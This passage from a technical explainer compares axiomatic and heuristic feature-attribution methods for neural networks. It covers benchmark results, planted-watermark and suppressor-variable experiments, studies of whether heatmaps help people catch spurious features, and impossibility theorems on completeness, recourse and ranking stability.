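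Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because attributions come without a stated interpretation. A list of numbers could be a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a way to select the most important ones. Each criterion tests one such interpretation, so users have to decide which one matters for their purpose. Shanklin and colleagues apply this argument to the reasons lenders give rejected applicants, a case discussed later.

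Their argument explains the four-feature example well, since every number in it is exact, but it doesn't justify the flaws in tests on real images. A test measures the wrong thing if a grey rectangle lowers a score because the network wasn't trained on images containing one, or if a blurred heatmap scores best because ROAR favors large holes.

Conflicts also appear in recent benchmarks, as in these average results from Kavak and Wachinger for image classifiers. Correlation measures how closely the attributions for random groups of pixels track the fall in output when those pixels are removed. Pointing is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Class similarity compares heatmaps for two classes, as described above.

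| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Correlation (higher) | Pointing (higher) | Class similarity (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 | 0.670 | 0.562 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.690 | 0.620 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.820 | 0.612 |
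| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Among the first four methods, gradient times input scores best on deletion and correlation, the absolute gradient on insertion and class similarity, and the guided path on pointing. A researcher who prefers any of these three could therefore choose a measure on which it scores best. The measures don't always conflict, since averaging over noise baselines beats all four methods on every measure in the table. But its highest correlation is only 0.207, so its attributions predict the effect of removing random groups of pixels rather poorly.

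Pointing mainly tests plausibility. Guided Grad-CAM pointed to the object in 91% of images on the ResNet-50 networks, but its correlation was about zero.

### Do axiomatic methods need these tests?

An axiomatic method automatically passes the infidelity test when the only change tested is setting every feature to its baseline. The predicted fall in output is then the sum of all the attributions, which completeness guarantees will equal the actual fall. Sarpong and Commey point out that completeness is proved for the method and doesn't depend on the data. A perfect result on this test is therefore no evidence that the attributions are good.

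Completeness also has no bearing on tests that use only rankings. If the attributions have a positive total and the output has risen from its baseline, multiplying them all by a suitable positive number makes them complete. This doesn't change the ranking, so the results for deletion, insertion and ROAR stay the same. In the dog example, an attribution of 0.9 to the grass and 0 to everything else would be complete, even though the grass has no effect on the output.

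The other axioms rule out that attribution, since they require a feature the network doesn't use to get zero. But they don't guarantee good test results. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* found that integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR with a dataset of small images, and cited this as a reason to benchmark methods even when they satisfy axioms. ROAR's bias towards smooth heatmaps weakens that example, but the benchmark table, whose measures don't require retraining, supports the same conclusion. On four of its five measures, integrated gradients with a black baseline does worse than the plain absolute gradient, gradient times input, or both.

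## How do the methods do when the right answer is known?

Researchers can remove some of the doubts about these tests by building a case in which they already know what the network relies on. They usually plant a feature in the training data, such as a watermark on one class of image, and train a network that depends on it. A good attribution should then highlight the watermark. Axiomatic and heuristic methods both do worse on such tests than their users might hope, and neither is consistently better.

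### Making sure of the answer

A network may ignore a feature planted in its training data, so planting one doesn't establish what the right attribution is. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that classified every training image correctly using only the planted objects at the edge of the picture, although the designers had also planted informative objects in the centre. A benchmark that assumed the network used all the planted objects would have penalised an attribution for correctly leaving out the central ones.

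Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this by making the rest of the image useless for predicting the label. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the planted feature according to the new labels. A two-class classifier that doesn't use this feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = ½$ the labels are random, so a network that gets 95% of new images right must be using the planted feature.

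Researchers can also measure the right answer on the trained network. FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, lets them remove a part such as the wings and record how much the network's output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are not off-distribution.

### Recent benchmarks

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to bird silhouettes, time series traced from the birds' outlines, and a table with three numerical features. They tested nine methods, six of which appear below. Similarity is 1 if a method distributes importance exactly as the measured answer does. Separation measures how well the scores distinguish relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a random map gets 0.5.

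| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, separation | Time series, similarity | Table, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | – |

The benchmark more or less guarantees the gradient's near-perfect score on the table, because its "right answer" is the change in output when a feature falls by one step out of 100, which is practically a slope. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP measure a different quantity, each feature's contribution relative to a baseline.

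The silhouette results are also hard to interpret. The similarity scores of the top three methods have standard deviations above 0.4, so the differences between them aren't meaningful. LIME and KernelSHAP separate relevant pixels well largely because both score whole regions, and the software that draws the regions has already separated the bird from its background. KernelSHAP also used only 25 samples per image. It may do so poorly on time series because it treats each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

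Other benchmarks also base their right answers on one kind of attribution. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses gradient times input, calculated on the formula that generated the labels, as the right answer for its nonlinear data. *XAI-Units* (2025) calculates its answers relative to a baseline, which suits methods that use one. It's worth checking how each benchmark defines the right answer before comparing scores.

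### Does the heatmap show what the network learned?

Planted watermarks seem to avoid this difficulty, because any sensible definition of importance should give credit to a watermark that the network depends on. Less obviously, the credit should mostly disappear when the network doesn't depend on the watermark.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested attribution methods using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In a second set, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, which made it uninformative. A third set had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 networks on each set. The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their probability of scoring a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat fell from 0.92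 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative.

The attributions barely reflected whether the watermark had been informative in training. Clark and colleagues tested the deconvnet, integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP, and measured how much importance each assigned to the watermarked area relative to the rest of the image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while its informativeness in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector. The watermark also received much less importance when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers, as one would expect from methods that multiply a slope by the pixel's value.

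Some of this credit may be deserved. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so the watermark did affect their outputs. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the attributions, which might have shown whether a watermark pushed the network towards "dog". But anyone who sees a watermark highlighted in such a heatmap and concludes that the network has learned a shortcut will often be wrong.

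A medical version of the experiment gives similar results. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a hospital tag to one class of images in three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. It counted a network as relying on the tag if adding the tag to other images switched the prediction to the tagged class for at least 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%. The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

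| Method | Hand, relies on tag | Hand, normal | Knee, relies on tag | Knee, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

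Integrated gradients had the widest gap on hands, and guided backpropagation had the widest on knees and dogs. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better when the network did not use the tag. All four methods did poorly when the planted feature was a blurred background, which has no outline to highlight.

These tests also assume that someone has an image with the tag in it. Without one, the heatmap can't highlight the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods don't reveal a spurious feature that the user isn't already looking for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown spurious features.

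Pooling attributions over many images may help too. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on varying shares of the training images. At a share of 25%, the basic LRP rule gave the watermark an average rank of about 2.3 among 12 image segments, although the watermark changed accuracy by only 3.6%. At larger shares, its rank rose only slightly, to 1.5, while the change in accuracy grew to 50%. LRP therefore revealed the network's reliance on the watermark at a lower share than accuracy did, although Clark and colleagues' results suggest comparing such rankings with those from a network trained without the watermark.

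### How much of the credit lands in the right place?

Zhou and colleagues required that, when labels are assigned at random, practically all the attribution fall on the region containing the planted feature. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, planting a watermark, a blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue in the images. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy.

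None of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the region. SHAP, the only axiomatic method, did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often did better on images with a watermark than on those where its absence was the clue. LIME can test a visible watermark by covering it up, but it can't easily add a missing one.

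The same experiment can also check SHAP against Shapley's axioms. Suppose the original labels survive 80% of the time, so the bird is informative again. A perfect network's accuracy is 50% with no information, 100% with the planted feature, and at most 80% with the bird alone. The planted feature adds 50 percentage points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second. Averaging the two gives it a Shapley value of at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit. SHAP's attributions followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other planted features. The mismatch doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, because the 70% is a share of the network's accuracy over many images, whereas SHAP divides up the network's output on a single image.

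Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) covered more methods in an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network on images in which every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when no animal was present. They then compared each method's heatmaps with two versions of the right answer, both of which give the animal no importance. The first spreads importance evenly over the background. The second weights the background by the method's own heatmap for the same background without the animal.

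| Method | Match with even background | Match with own background map |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Expected gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Integrated gradients narrowly leads the first column, and KernelSHAP, the other well-known axiomatic method, is near the bottom of both. VarGrad is last in the first column and first in the second. The second answer key is partly circular, since each method's right answer depends in part on the method itself. Zhou and colleagues object to the first key as well. They found that a network trained on these pictures can also do well from the animals alone, so a heatmap that gives the animal some credit may be correct.

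Zhou and colleagues recommend that before trusting a method on a real network, developers train a network that must use a known feature and check whether the method identifies it. Clark and colleagues' results suggest also testing the method on a second network for which that feature is not useful.

### Features that cancel noise

Each planted feature so far has either helped predict the label or been useless to the network. A suppressor variable has no statistical relationship with the label but still improves predictions, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model adjusts each patient's reading for age.

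Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe the simplest case. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $\eta$ is noise that has nothing to do with it. The two features are

$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

and the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label exactly. Someone who saw only $x_2$ could do no better than guess, yet the model needs it. If $y = 1$ and $\eta = -3$, then $x_1 = -2$, and a model that went by the sign of $x_1$ alone would get the label wrong.

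If $y = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the input is $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input all give $(4, -3)$. The suppressor's attribution is three quarters as large as that of the feature that carries the information, with the opposite sign.

Conditional Shapley values also have this problem. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 3, knowing that $x_1$ is 4 raises the expected output from 0 to about 0.42, and also knowing $x_2$ raises it to 1. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves it at 0. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ about 0.71 and $x_2$ about 0.29.

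Wilming and colleagues analyzed a more general version, in which the noise in the two features is only correlated, and found that gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods all assign importance to the suppressor. In the best linear model, the suppressor's weight is $c s_1 / s_2$ times the informative feature's weight in absolute value, where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large, so keeping only the top-ranked features wouldn't remove it.

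Deletion tests would not expose this, because removing the suppressor makes the model worse. The 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, described earlier, were suppressors in this sense.

Methods that look at the data as well as the model can give suppressors zero. The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output. In the example this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, takes the linear model that LIME or a similar method has fitted near the input, then measures how each feature varies with that model's output across similar training examples. They tested it on

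$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

where $x_3$ is noise that contaminates the other two features. LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave $x_3$ substantial credit, and PatternLocal gave it almost none. It needs representative training data, which a user explaining someone else's model may not have.

### Is crediting a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues propose that, at least for the purposes people usually have in mind, a method should give a feature significant credit only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. A researcher looking for causes of the disease would otherwise waste time on age. An auditor who sees high importance on a protected characteristic might conclude that a hiring model exploits it, when the model may be removing its influence from other features.

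But $(4, -3)$ accurately describes the model. If the sensor that measures $x_2$ fails and reads 0, the output rises from 1 to 4, and an engineer would want to know that. Haufe and colleagues reply that changing the noise wouldn't affect the output, because $x_1$ would change too and the two effects would cancel. Both statements are true, but they concern different interventions.

Only $x_2$ changes between the baseline $(4, 0)$ and the input $(4, 3)$, and the output falls from 4 to 1, so the sensitivity axiom requires $x_2$ to get a nonzero attribution. No method can therefore satisfy that axiom and also give every suppressor an attribution of zero.

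The association requirement can also exclude features that matter only in combination. In Gjølbye and colleagues' example, the label is the sign of the product of two independent signals, one in $x_1$ and one in $x_2$. Each signal is equally likely to be positive or negative, so neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is related to the label by itself. Applied one feature at a time, the requirement would give no credit to any of the three features, including the two that determine the label. It seems better to treat which features the model responds to and which features are related to the label as separate questions, and to accept that the standard attribution methods address only the first.

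### Agreement with radiologists

Real medical images have no built-in right answer, so researchers often compare heatmaps with what experts mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022), the best-known such comparison for chest X-rays, tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven did significantly worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind that benchmark on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, and it did better when the network was more confident.

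A score like this depends both on whether the network uses the same area a radiologist would and on whether the heatmap shows the area the network uses. By itself, it therefore measures only plausibility, as in the earlier example of the pneumonia watermark. It becomes evidence of faithfulness if there is independent evidence that the network uses the diseased area, such as a drop in its output when a realistic edit removes the disease.

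Experts can also be wrong about what is informative. Haufe and colleagues point out that a network may use a real statistical pattern that medicine hasn't discovered yet, in which case a radiologist would reject a correct explanation. An explanation that highlighted a suppressor would look just as wrong to the radiologist.

### Do heatmaps help people catch a bad model?

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the network's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the product.

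| Heatmap | Normal network | Relies on background | Trained with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

These ratings are medians, and with integrated gradients the median was the same for the normal network and the one that relied on the background. Most people who saw the latter said the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, but many were still unsure whether to reject the network. People rejected the network trained with wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. The heatmaps would have helped little there, because for mislabelled training images they looked much the same whether the network had learned the right label or the wrong one.

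The 2022 study had 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions. For a network that relied on a spurious feature, the control group's median rating was 4 and the SmoothGrad group's was 3, so the heatmaps may have made people a little more cautious. Warning participants about possible spurious features didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating further. The only group that rejected the network received both the warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag". The study didn't include an axiomatic method.

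Another way to test people's understanding of a network is to ask them to predict its output. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and others in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output on new images. They also cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen and others, which found heatmaps no more effective than showing users the most similar training images.

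The testers in the 2020 study may have relied on the predictions because most people can recognise a dog. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on heatmaps in a task where they can't judge the answer themselves. They would also be less able to notice a misleading heatmap.

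## What do the axioms fail to guarantee?

Completeness involves only a model's outputs at the baseline and at the input. The other axioms restrict how a method divides the difference between them, but none concerns what happens when the input changes slightly, which users often want to know. The axioms therefore don't guarantee that a rejected loan applicant who sees a positive attribution for income would raise the score by earning more, or that a feature doesn't matter when an auditor sees a zero for it.

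### Same attribution, different behaviour

Suppose a model has a single feature $t$, with baseline 0 and input 1. Let $f(t) = t$, and let

$$g(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & t \le ½ \\ 2 - t & t > ½ \end{cases}$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives $t$ an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing $t$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of $f$ to 1.1 and lowers the output of $g$ to 0.9. For positive inputs, $g$ equals $3\,\text{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(t - ½)$, so a network needs only two ReLUs to compute it.

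Kumar and colleagues' scoring example, described earlier, showed that the natural reading of an attribution can mislead. Here a more careful reading wouldn't help either, because the two models have identical attributions. Two more functions complete the picture:

| Model | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | 1 |
| $3t$ up to ½, then $2 - t$ | 1 | −1 |
| $2t$ up to ½, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
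| $2t$ up to ½, then $2 - 2t$ | 0 | −2 |

The last row doesn't violate any axiom. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature the model never uses, but it also allows a score of zero for a feature the model does use. The sensitivity axiom applies only when the outputs at the baseline and the input differ, and here both are 0.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. They consider tests that read a model's attributions at one input and decide which of two behaviours, A or B, the model has near that input. Behaviour A might be "rises with income" and B "falls with income". Let $r_A$ be the test's lowest probability of being right on any model with behaviour A, and $r_B$ the same for B. For any complete and linear method and a rich enough class of models,

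$$r_A + r_B \le 1.$$

Flipping a coin gives ½ and ½, and always answering A gives 1 and 0. So in the worst case, no test based on the attributions beats guessing. For example, if a test answers "rising" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 1, it is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$.

The proof for many features uses models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. Linearity, as the theorem uses it, requires each feature of such a model to get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Completeness then determines that attribution:

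$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X'_j)]$$

Here $X'_j$ is the feature's baseline value, which may be fixed or drawn from a distribution. Two models that differ only in $f_j$ can have any two behaviours near $x_j$ and still have the same attributions for every feature. We can make the attributions match by raising or lowering each version of $f_j$ further from $x_j$ until its baseline average is the same distance below its value at $x_j$. A test that uses only the attributions therefore cannot distinguish the two behaviours.

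This argument needs two assumptions. First, the class of models must allow any behaviour near the input to be combined with any values elsewhere, as neural networks do. Second, at least part of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, $f$ would get 0.1 and $g$ would get −0.1, so the attributions would show the direction. But an attribution with a baseline that close measures a small change, and most users choose baselines that represent absence or an average case.

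The theorem limits how much anyone can infer from an attribution method's result. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

This limitation doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. At the input it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, which distinguishes them. More generally, if a feature changes by a small amount $\delta$ and the function's curvature is at most $M$, the slope predicts the change in output with an error of at most $M\delta^2/2$. The predicted direction is therefore correct whenever the slope exceeds $M\delta/2$ in magnitude, which holds for any non-zero slope if the change is small enough. In a ReLU network, the prediction is exact until the change crosses a kink.

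The gradient can be just as misleading for larger changes. At $t = 0.4$, the slope of $g$ is 3, but increasing $t$ by 1 lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.6. Smilkov and colleagues observed that slopes fluctuate rapidly in image networks, which could make the gradient misleading even for small changes.

### How often do attributions mislead?

Attributions can mislead in an average case as well as in the worst case, which might involve only models that nobody ever trains. Suppose a one-feature model consists of two straight pieces that meet halfway between the baseline and the input, with slopes drawn independently from the same distribution and equally likely to be positive or negative. The attribution has the sign of the average slope. This sign is wrong at the input if the first piece slopes the opposite way from the second and is steeper. Each condition holds half the time, so the sign is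 wrong in 25% of models. As the meeting point moves toward the input, the first piece counts for more and the error rate approaches 50%. Slopes in a trained network are unlikely to be independent, so real error rates could be lower.

Anyone who can run the network can avoid such errors by changing the feature and looking at the new output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query, which a later section covers.

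### What extra knowledge can rescue

The theorem depends on being able to alter a model far from the input without changing it nearby. Restricting the models rules out some of these alterations. Taimeskhanov and Garreau interpret the result to mean that if the assumptions about the model are too general, a large positive attribution doesn't establish that a feature is important.

For the networks without bias terms that Hesse and colleagues studied, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input, so dividing each attribution by the feature's value, if it isn't zero, gives the exact slope. This class can't contain $f$ and $g$ or any similar pair, because the output has to change in proportion as the input moves away from zero.

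A limit on curvature also helps. If a one-feature model's curvature is at most $M$ and its attribution over a distance of 1 is $A$, its slope at the input is at least $A - M/2$. With $M = 0.5$, any attribution above 0.25 guarantees that the output is rising at the input. An ordinary ReLU network has no such limit because its slope can jump at a kink. The slope of $g$, for example, jumps from 3 to −1.

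If the output never falls as a feature rises, integrated gradients and single-baseline Shapley values can't give that feature the wrong sign. But anyone who knows that the output never falls already knows the direction of the feature's effect without an attribution.

Another reply is that completeness was never meant to answer questions about local change. If the question is how much of the difference from the baseline is due to $t$, the attribution of 1 is correct for both $f$ and $g$. The gradient is just as unsuited to that question, as the earlier saturation example showed. Sarpong and Commey therefore think that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

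This reply successfully defends the methods, but not their use for recourse, which means changing the input to get a better outcome. A lender who wants to divide a score among the input features needs different information from an applicant who wants to change the score, but both are often given the same attributions.

Some researchers have responded by giving up the two axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) deliberately lets attributions add up to any total, citing the theorem as a main motivation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proves that its method is neither complete nor linear. The method learns which parts of a model to keep within a fixed budget, so only the differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would change their sum but not the result. If the model has only one part, that part gets the whole budget whatever its score, so its score stays at its starting value of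 0.

A method that falls outside the theorem can still be inaccurate, since even a random number generator is neither complete nor linear. Users still need evidence that the method's scores predict what they care about.

### When one number per feature is too few

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret, 2019) identified a related conflict. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each one. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that a map of local importance should stay the same throughout a region because the slopes do, a property they call weak dependence. They also want completeness, but define it more loosely than usual. The output must be recoverable from the map and the input together, though not necessarily by adding up the scores.

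No map can have both properties, they argue, because a linear function of $n$ features has $n$ weights and a bias, while the map has only $n$ numbers. But their definition, as stated, allows one to interleave the digits of the bias with those of a weight and store both in a single number. The result needs a continuity condition to rule this out. With completeness in the usual sense, the two properties conflict even for $f(t) = t$, because the attribution would have to stay constant while adding up to an output that changes.

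Their example shows how this affects integrated gradients:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both are at most 1} \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both exceed 1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a zero baseline, the attributions are:

| Input | Attributions | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

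The output is three times as steep in $x_1$ as in $x_2$ at all three inputs, but the ranking of the two features reverses. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive. The reversal makes sense if the attributions are read as a division of the output, because the line starts in a region where $x_2$ matters more, and that region contains a larger share of the line when the input is close to it.

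Their solution is to give credit to the biases as well. For a ReLU network with biases $b$,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}.$$

For the earlier unit $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ at $(1, 1)$, each input gets 1 and the bias gets −1, which sum to the output of 1. This satisfies both of Srinivas and Fleuret's requirements, but only by using more numbers than there are features. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the input gets 0 and a bias gets 1, which is little use to someone who wants to know what $x$ contributed. The heatmap they derive for images combines all these terms into one score per pixel, and is only an approximation.

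Interactions create a similar shortage. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) looks for scores that predict how the output changes when any set of features is added to an all-zero input. The smallest version of its example is $x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3$, with all three features equal to 1. The scores that minimise the total error over the eight possible sets are $(0, 1, 0)$, with an error of 2. These scores add up to 1, but the output is 2, so they violate completeness. Requiring completeness raises the smallest possible error to 4. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give $(½, 1, ½)$, which has that error. In this example, completeness makes the scores correct for the full set of features but increases their total error over the other sets.

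You et al. report that the smallest total error grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of sets grows faster still, so the average error shrinks. It would shrink even if every feature scored zero, because most sets leave both products at zero. More usefully, they find that scoring groups of features can remove the error altogether. In the small example, giving 1 to the pair $x_1, x_2$ and 1 to the pair $x_2, x_3$ predicts every set correctly. Their system trains a network to find such groups, since the user generally doesn't know them in advance.

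### Advice that has to jump

No choice of axioms can guarantee that attributions are robust and provide recourse for every model. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat an attribution as a direction in which to change the input. It provides recourse if, whenever the person could achieve their goal by a change they can manage, it points in the direction of such a change. It is robust if it varies continuously with the input. They prove that for almost any goal that depends on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

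The function $f(x) = x^2$ illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose someone wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can change $x$ by at most 1. Moving left works if $x$ is at most 0.25, and moving right works if $x$ is at least −0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. An attribution of zero indicates neither direction, even though moving either way would work at that point.

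SmoothGrad gives this function an attribution of $2x$, so it fails at $x = 0$. For integrated gradients, Fokkema and colleagues use $e^{-x^2}$, a bell-shaped curve, with a baseline of 0 and a user who wants to lower the output. The attribution is negative on both sides of the peak. Read as a direction, it points left, which is the wrong way for someone far enough to the right. This failure depends on an odd reading of the score, because a negative attribution means only that moving away from the baseline has lowered the output. The failure at $x = 0$ is harder to dismiss, because the input equals the baseline there and the attribution is zero, although moving far enough in either direction would achieve the user's goal.

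They also give a practical example, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A website accepts a profile picture if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. When the two are equally bright, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients give every pixel a score of zero. One version of LIME gives every pixel the same large positive score, and SHAP gives every pixel a tiny negative one. Darkening only the background would get the picture accepted, but brightening or darkening the whole picture would not.

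Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this result applies to every attribution method, axiomatic or heuristic. It also applies to counterfactual explanations, which describe a nearby input that would get the desired output. These explanations always provide recourse when it is possible, but they change abruptly wherever two different counterfactual inputs are equally close. Such points may be rare, but people on either side of one get very different advice.

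Losing robustness may be acceptable, since two similar applicants can both receive good advice even if one should move left and the other right. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse ahead of robustness, and they also suggest presenting several options instead of a single direction. The conflict disappears for some simple models. If any mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted, each person has a unique nearest accepted input, which shifts gradually as their features change.

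### Rankings that change with retraining

A more recent impossibility result concerns differences between models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A faithful ranking follows the order of the attributions in a given model, whether or not those attributions reflect how the model works. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking places one feature of every pair above the other. Caraker et al. note in a footnote that this sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up.

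The proof takes a few lines. If two features carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another may produce a model that relies more on the second. A fixed ranking has to place one feature above the other, so it contradicts the attributions of one of the models. For neural networks, the random starting weights can decide which feature the model relies on more.

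The conflict seems common. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. For a pair of interchangeable features, retraining reverses the order up to half the time. In a credit model they describe, income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the main reason a lender gives for a rejection could depend on a random seed.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a defect in Shapley values or any other formula. The models do differ, and the attributions may describe each one correctly. The result concerns a feature's overall importance, such as the average size of its SHAP values across many cases, rather than its attribution for a single prediction. It doesn't rest on Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

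Their remedy is to train many models, average the attributions and report a tie when the data don't separate two features. They find that averaging over 25 or more models reduces the rate of reversals to below 1%. The averaged ranking suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for a task. But a rejected applicant was judged by one model, and if that model relied on income, a tie between income and debt would misdescribe the decision.

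## Which family does better inside language models?

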